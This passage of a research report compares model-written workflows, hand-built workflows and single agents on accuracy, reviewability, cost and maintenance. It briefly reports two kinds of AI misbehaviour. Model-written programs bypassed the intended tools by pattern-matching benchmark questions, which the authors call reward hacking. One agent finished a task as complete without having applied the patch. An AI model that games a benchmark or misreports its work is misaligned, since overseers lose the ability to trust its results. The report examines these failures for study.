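| Model-written workflow | Model | 0.76 | 0.67 |

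On the other three tasks (scheduling meetings, planning trips and the basketball rules), the workflow writers produced ordinary programs that never call a language model. These programs extract the facts from the question by matching text patterns, then search for a solution. On trip planning, this raised the score from 0.21 to 1.00. Kumar and colleagues call this "reward hacking" because the programs bypass the tools that the designers meant them to use, but they also report that most of the programs worked on new cases.

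These shortcuts account for most of the improvement. The fully model-written system led the hand-built workflow by 21 points across all eight tasks, but by only about 4 on the five tasks that needed a language model. With human tools, the lead shrank from 14 points to 7.

The model's workflows still usually beat the hand-built ones on the MuSR puzzles, where Kumar and colleagues found no shortcuts. With human-made tools, they scored 8 to 13 points higher on all three kinds of puzzle. With the model's own tools, they scored 13 points higher on tracking objects and 19 higher on assigning people to teams, but 14 lower on murder mysteries.

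These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The table gives each model-written workflow's score from the round that did best on the evaluation cases, while the hand-built workflows were tested on new cases. When Kumar and colleagues later tried one of the model-written workflows on 50 held-out team puzzles, its score fell from 76% to 70%. That is still higher than the hand-built workflow's 61% with the same model, but 50 puzzles are too few to be conclusive.

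In this experiment, the hand-built workflow scored about 12 points higher than the agent on the five tasks, with human-made tools throughout. By the formula, fixing the steps in advance raised the score by about 19 points, and having people write them instead of a model lowered it by about 7.

The 19-point gap is harder to interpret because different models did the planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the workflow, but the ReAct agent planned with an older DeepSeek model, which often made faulty tool calls. A Gemini agent might have closed much of the gap. The workflow did show that a program can store a strong model's planning for a weaker model to use.

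The +7 points may also understate the effect of human authorship, because a model given human-written tools also gets much of how a person broke down the task. In a wider set of runs on 15 tasks, Gemini wrote a first workflow from the tools alone, and on eight tasks its scores exactly matched those of the hand-built workflow. Most of these tasks had only three or four tools, so there may have been one obvious order to call them in. The model-written tools also reflect some human work, since the model derived them from recorded runs of an agent that used the human-written ones.

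A workflow also seems to need testing before it works well. Kumar and colleagues' main comparison, on 19 tasks, had the DeepSeek model write a new program for every case and run it untested. These programs averaged 0.49, below both the ReAct agent (0.56) and the hand-built workflow (0.64). The refund shop would take the same risk if it had a model write a new program for each customer. If it used one program for all refunds, it could test it on old requests first.

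In some cases, people still write better workflows than models do. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, the human-designed scaffold beat the average model-written one with both target models.

### Would a single agent do as well?

A model-written workflow can beat a developer's and still be unnecessary if a single agent could do the task without it. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests part of this possibility. It uses GPT-4o-mini to run workflows that Claude Sonnet 4 designed, some with AFlow and some with a new method called OneFlow, and runs each workflow in two ways. In the usual way, each step is a separate model call with its own role and sees only what the code passes to it. In the other, the model plays each role in turn within a single conversation and sees everything so far.

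Workflows scored nearly the same whether they ran as separate calls or in one conversation. Over six benchmarks, AFlow's workflows averaged 78.9% with separate calls and 77.7% in one conversation, while OneFlow's averaged about 79% either way. The model averaged 72.9% when it answered directly, without a workflow.

Separate agents therefore added almost nothing, but the experiment provides less evidence about fixed steps. The workflow's code determined the next step in both versions, so even in the single conversation the model couldn't choose its own order. The workflows still scored 5 to 6 points higher than asking the question directly, which suggests that the steps, or at least the extra computation they involved, were useful.

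*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written workflows with a single agent that has the same computing budget. Both run on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

| Test | Workflow | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc (questions about long documents) | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| DocFinQA (questions about financial reports) | 33.0% | 38.0% |
| MMLongBench-Doc, harder version | 51.6% | 12.3% |

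Guo and colleagues argue that tasks in the two standard benchmarks don't need a workflow, because each is one question about one document. Their survey of 20 published methods for generating workflows suggests that such simple tasks are common, since 85 of the 121 datasets used to evaluate those methods consisted of single math questions, short factual questions or small programming exercises. With 200 questions per test, though, chance could explain either of the single agent's leads.

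Guo and colleagues make the tasks harder by joining several questions into one or hiding the right document among decoys, which leaves more material than the model can usefully read at once. The workflow's 39-point lead on the harder version is far too large to be chance, but it depends on how the tasks were built. Joined questions are easy to separate again, and a developer could write a loop that answers them one by one. The result is therefore good evidence that dividing up such tasks helps, but not that a model has to do the dividing.

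The workflow also scored 11 points higher on the harder version than on the original, so the two tests must differ in more than difficulty. Guo and colleagues treat the reversal as proof that it can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. In their main experiment, on harder versions of 12 datasets, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B scored 47.5% with workflows it had written and 30.8% as a single agent with tools.

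A complicated workflow can also lower a model's score. Du and colleagues tried SWIFT's workflows with three other models on six benchmarks each, and 16 of the 18 scores rose compared with a direct call. But Google's small open model Gemma-3-12B fell from 58.2% to 48.4% on competition mathematics, where the workflow samples several solutions, takes a vote and extracts the final answer. Du and colleagues suspect that Gemma did not follow the instructions reliably at each step, so its errors accumulated.

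A model writing a workflow can fail to foresee cases, just as a developer can. SWIFT wrote a workflow for a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, based on examples that were all about arithmetic. Some of the questions were word puzzles that depended on counting letters. The workflow had no path for these, much as the refund shop's chain had none for a closed card, and it pushed the model towards numerical calculations that didn't help.

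### Can a person review a model-written workflow?

The search loops keep or discard a workflow based on its score. A team that wants a bounded system would also want someone to read the workflow before it is deployed, which is easy in principle because a workflow is only code and prompts. The software that Kumar and colleagues built saves the code before and after each revision, along with the model's reason for the change, so a reviewer can read one change at a time. The reviewer can also set rules beforehand, such as forbidding the model from altering the calculator.

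The programs that bypassed the language model are hard to review fully, and some were hundreds of steps long. A reviewer could confirm that such a program never calls a model and has no way to spend money, which already puts firm limits on what it can do. It would be much harder to tell which sentences the program will misread, because its patterns suit the regular wording of benchmark questions and customers describe their travel plans in their own words. One of the two methods that Kumar and colleagues used reduces this danger by telling the model that writes the program that no answer is better than a wrong one. When the program returns no answer, the case goes to an ordinary model call. Kumar and colleagues concede that these programs can defeat the aim of a system that people can understand, and they leave the auditing of learned workflows to later research.

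Even in a short program, missing branches are harder to notice than wrong steps. A reviewer at the refund shop would probably spot a line that sends money to a card that isn't on the order. To notice that the program has no branch for closed cards, she would have to think of closed cards, which the shop's developer failed to do. Review gives people control over the steps in the program, but it raises coverage only if the reviewer knows about cases the model missed. Running the program on a few hundred old requests might reveal more of these cases.

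Designers can make the reviewer's work easier by asking for simpler workflows. OneFlow gives each workflow the score

α·P − β·C

where P is its performance, C is its running cost, and α and β set how much each one counts. One model proposes improvements and another looks for savings. On the six benchmarks, the resulting workflows matched AFlow's average accuracy, at between an eighth and just over half of the cost. They use fewer agents but longer prompts, so some of what a reviewer has to read moves from the code into the prompts.

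Du and colleagues also found that extra complexity did not help. When they removed the rules on output format, the model wrote workflows with more steps, including redundant votes and error-recovery branches, and average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 82.0% to 77.9%.

Cadet and colleagues limited complexity directly by letting GPT-5.4 combine only six standard arrangements of model calls and capping each workflow at 20 calls. Someone who had learned the six arrangements could read any of the workflows quickly, but would still have to read the prompts carefully because their wording affected the scores so much.

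The amount of review also depends on how often the model writes a new workflow. If one workflow handles all refunds, the shop needs to review it carefully once, and again whenever the program changes. In Guo and colleagues' work, the model writes a new workflow for every task, so a person would have to approve each one, much like an agent's plan. Zafin already asks people to approve a plan for each feature that its coding agents build. Approving each plan is practical when the work would take a developer days, but hardly practical for a $60 refund.

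These studies tested model-written workflows without human edits, so the scores don't show how much a review would improve a workflow or reduce its performance. For instance, a reviewer who insisted on the intended tools in the trip-planning task would have rejected a program that got every case right.

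## What does run-time flexibility cost in money, time and upkeep?

A success rate doesn't show what each success costs. A developer pays to build a system before it handles any cases, then pays for model calls and servers on every run, and some of those runs fail. Let B be the build cost, n the number of tasks the system attempts, r the running cost per task and s the success rate. The total bill is B + n·r and the number of successes is n·s, so:

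cost per successful task = (B/n + r) / s

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the simpler ratio r/s, which is the expected cost of one correct answer if each retry is independent. The ratio leaves out build cost. This omission matters little when comparing models on benchmark questions, but it matters a lot to a business that pays a developer for several weeks.

Dividing cost by success can reverse a ranking based on success alone. The prompted agents that Dennis and colleagues tested failed less often than the enforced ones, but a successful travel conversation cost 11.6 cents with prompting and 10.1 cents with enforcement. The number of tasks can also change the ranking, as these invented figures for the refund shop show:

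| | Fixed chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build cost | $5,000 | $500 |
| Running cost per request | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| Success rate | 85% | 95% |
| Cost per success over 10,000 requests | $0.61 | $0.26 |
| Cost per success over 100,000 requests | $0.08 | $0.22 |

The formula assumes that a failure only wastes the run. If each failed request also takes $5 of staff time, the agent becomes cheaper again even at 100,000 requests, at about $0.46 per request compared with $0.82 for the chain. But if each of the agent's failures sends a $60 refund to the wrong person, failures add an average of $3 to every request.

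### A script and an agent on the same website

In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) measured the running costs of two systems built for a breast specialist in Brazil, who needed to collect her patients' mammogram and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal. The first was a script, with no language model, that logs in, searches for each patient and downloads the right reports. The second was an agent in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite chose each click. Its prompt listed the steps to follow, and it shared the script's code for filtering reports by date and keyword. Both systems processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

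| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Correct reports collected, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents collected | 5 | 11 |

At those speeds, the script would process a list of 69 patients in about 18 minutes and the agent in about four hours. Daily quotas on model access also limited the team to 16 patients a day.

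Schulz and colleagues describe the two systems as equally reliable because both scored 100% on logins, searches and complete downloads. The download score is hard to reconcile with the table, which shows that the agent missed five of the 71 reports in the first round and found all of them in the second. The team could not explain the difference, but the developers traced the script's five wrong documents to a fault in the code and corrected it.

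The experiment is weaker evidence about hand-built workflows that contain model calls. Some of the script's savings come from using no model, and a workflow that called one twice per patient would cost more. The portal's layout also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could adapt to a new one. Although the paper's title includes the word "Maintenance", the team did not measure the effort of building or maintaining either system.

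Evidence on whether agents do better than scripts on more varied interfaces is mixed. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (2026) compared scripting tools and agents on 35 websites. On pages with complex layouts, the agent Simular.ai extracted the complete, correct data in every run, while the agent Claude did so in 57% of runs. The two scripting tools succeeded in 80% and 20%.

Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, tested automation on a web form whose fields move after every entry. A script built in UiPath, a commercial automation tool, completed the form in all ten runs because its developer knew in advance that the fields would move. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 also found the right fields, but its session froze before it finished.

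### How many tasks it takes to repay the build cost

In the healthcare experiment, the script saved $0.157 per downloaded report, a figure that needs no further adjustment for the success rate. Assuming the script cost $3,000 more to build than the agent, it would pay for itself after about 19,100 reports ($3,000/$0.157). Each round of the study collected 71 reports, so a single clinic would need about 269 rounds to recover the extra cost. A company serving hundreds of clinics could recover it in one round.

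If the laboratory redesigns its portal before the script has paid for itself, a $1,000 repair moves the break-even point to about 25,500 reports, and a complete rebuild for another $3,000 moves it to about 38,200. If redesigns are frequent, the script may never pay for itself. A clinic that collects 1,000 reports between redesigns saves $157 in that period, so a $300 repair after each redesign would cost more than the script saves. This calculation favours the agent because it assumes the agent can handle every new layout without developer work.

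Průcha and colleagues measured build time, which few studies do. For a task that involved copying details from four invoices, the UiPath script took about 240 minutes to develop and the agent's prompt took about 15. They built each system only once, and the developer spent about half of the 240 minutes learning to use text recognition and correcting a formatting mistake. The script then succeeded in all ten runs, while the agent succeeded in six of ten and cost about $0.28 a run.

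If a developer is paid $60 an hour and the script costs nothing to run, the script becomes cheaper per success than the agent after about 460 runs. Ignoring the agent's failures would raise that figure to about 800 runs. Průcha and colleagues suggest that agents may suit small automations that run infrequently, which is consistent with this calculation.

A model can also write the script, which makes it cheaper to build. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) estimates that collecting data from 500 web pages would cost about $150 in model charges with an agent that takes five steps per page, or $15 if the software reuses most of its earlier work. Having a model write the steps once would cost less than $0.10. Chundru works for Selfotix, an automation company, and the estimate excludes the time a person spends checking and correcting the script. In tests on three kinds of task, 80% to 94% of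 attempts produced a script that could run. *Compiled AI* (2026) found that after about 17 tasks, generated code had used fewer tokens overall, including those used to write it, than calling a model directly each time.

### Why the same model can cost 139 times as much

An agent's cost also depends heavily on its scaffold. In August 2026, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues gave seven scaffolds the same software task (*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, 2026). The agent had to find an issue in an online code repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit the change, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The team checked the repository instead of relying on the agent's report.

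All seven scaffolds run agent loops, so none of them is a hand-built workflow. An open model with 27 billion parameters, small enough for a single workstation, completed the task at least once under every scaffold. Its runs ranged from 17,416 input tokens under a minimal scaffold called Tau to 2,418,828 under OpenAI's Codex, about 139 times as many.

The scaffold doesn't account for the whole difference. Codex had an MCP server attached, with descriptions of 44 tools for working with the repository, while Tau used ordinary command-line programs. Among completed runs that used only the command line, the largest token count was 17.6 times the smallest. The team ran each of these configurations once in the main experiment. When they repeated configurations, the largest count was typically 1.5 times the smallest, and at most 5.4 times, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 17.6-fold difference.

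The main cause is repetition, because the scaffold sends the model the instructions, the tool descriptions and the earlier conversation again on every turn. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up b tokens and each turn adds g more, then a run of T turns sends

b·T + g·T(T − 1)/2

input tokens in total. Claude Code, for example, starts with about 22,000 tokens, which include the descriptions of 27 built-in tools. Over ten turns that each add 500 tokens, it would send 242,500. A scaffold that started with 1,000 would send 32,500 for the same work. Extra turns make this worse because the history grows as well, and the expensive Codex run made 108 tool calls. Providers charge less for repeated text, often by about 90%, so the difference in the actual bill can be smaller.

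Alier Forment and colleagues conclude that "generality has a running cost", which users pay on every task whether or not they need it. A shop that used a general coding agent to handle refunds would pay for descriptions of file-editing tools with every request. It could remove those tools and still let the model choose the order of the remaining steps. Part of an agent's cost therefore comes from unused tools, and users can avoid it without writing a workflow. The team could not isolate which features made the minimal scaffolds cheap, because those scaffolds differ from the others in several ways.

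### Upkeep

Someone has to update a workflow whenever the cases it handles change. The refund shop would add a branch for closed cards, then perhaps another for gift vouchers, and test both. Scripts that operate websites need updating more often because other companies can change the pages without warning.

In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their benchmark uses scripts to fetch current answers from websites for 320 questions whose answers change over time, such as which concerts are on tomorrow. About 5% of the scripts needed repair during the formal evaluation, whose main results cover six days in January 2026. If scripts kept breaking at that rate, about half would need a repair within 12 weeks, but six days is too short for a firm forecast.

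A model repaired every broken script that Zhou and colleagues observed. Repair started when a script crashed, returned nothing or gave an obviously invalid answer, so a script that returned a plausible but wrong answer could go unnoticed. The team estimates that writing and maintaining one script by hand takes about four hours, while their model-assisted process needs about three minutes of human time. With this process, the cost of using a model depends on how often websites change rather than how often the script runs.

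The staffing evidence is mostly anecdotal. For *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (2024), Wornow, Narayan and colleagues interviewed leaders at two organisations that had used scripted bots without language models. At a hospital, quarterly updates to the patient record system and changes to insurers' websites kept breaking the bot. At a large company, two full-time employees monitored a single invoice bot. With the bot, five people did work that had taken 20, but the company decided not to automate other processes this way.

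An agent would still need some of that monitoring. The two employees fixed faults and added new invoice formats, which an agent might handle without help. They also checked the bot's output, because a wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and an agent can make the same mistake. *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) puts maintenance of scripted software tests at 4 to 8 hours a month and the total cost at $200 to $600, compared with $1,550 to $2,760 for a browser agent. These figures appear to be estimates rather than records of hours worked.

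None of these studies records the hours people spend maintaining a language-model agent, but they show some of the work involved. Schulz and colleagues had to tell their agent never to repeat a patient search or return to the login page, and to avoid a slow data-extraction function that used up its token budget. In one run by Alier Forment and colleagues, an agent opened a pull request and finished without an error, although it had never applied the patch. Prompts in an agent or a workflow can also stop working well when the model changes, as the developers of C10 found.

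Agents need spending limits as well, because a failing agent may keep running. In Alier Forment and colleagues' experiment, the median failed run used about twice as many input tokens as the median completed one. Kumar and colleagues lost hundreds of dollars on poorly planned agent experiments. A cap on turns or spending would limit such losses, but a low cap would also stop some runs that were about to succeed. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) argues that the burden of oversight grows with a system's autonomy, and advises companies to use the least autonomy that does the job reliably.
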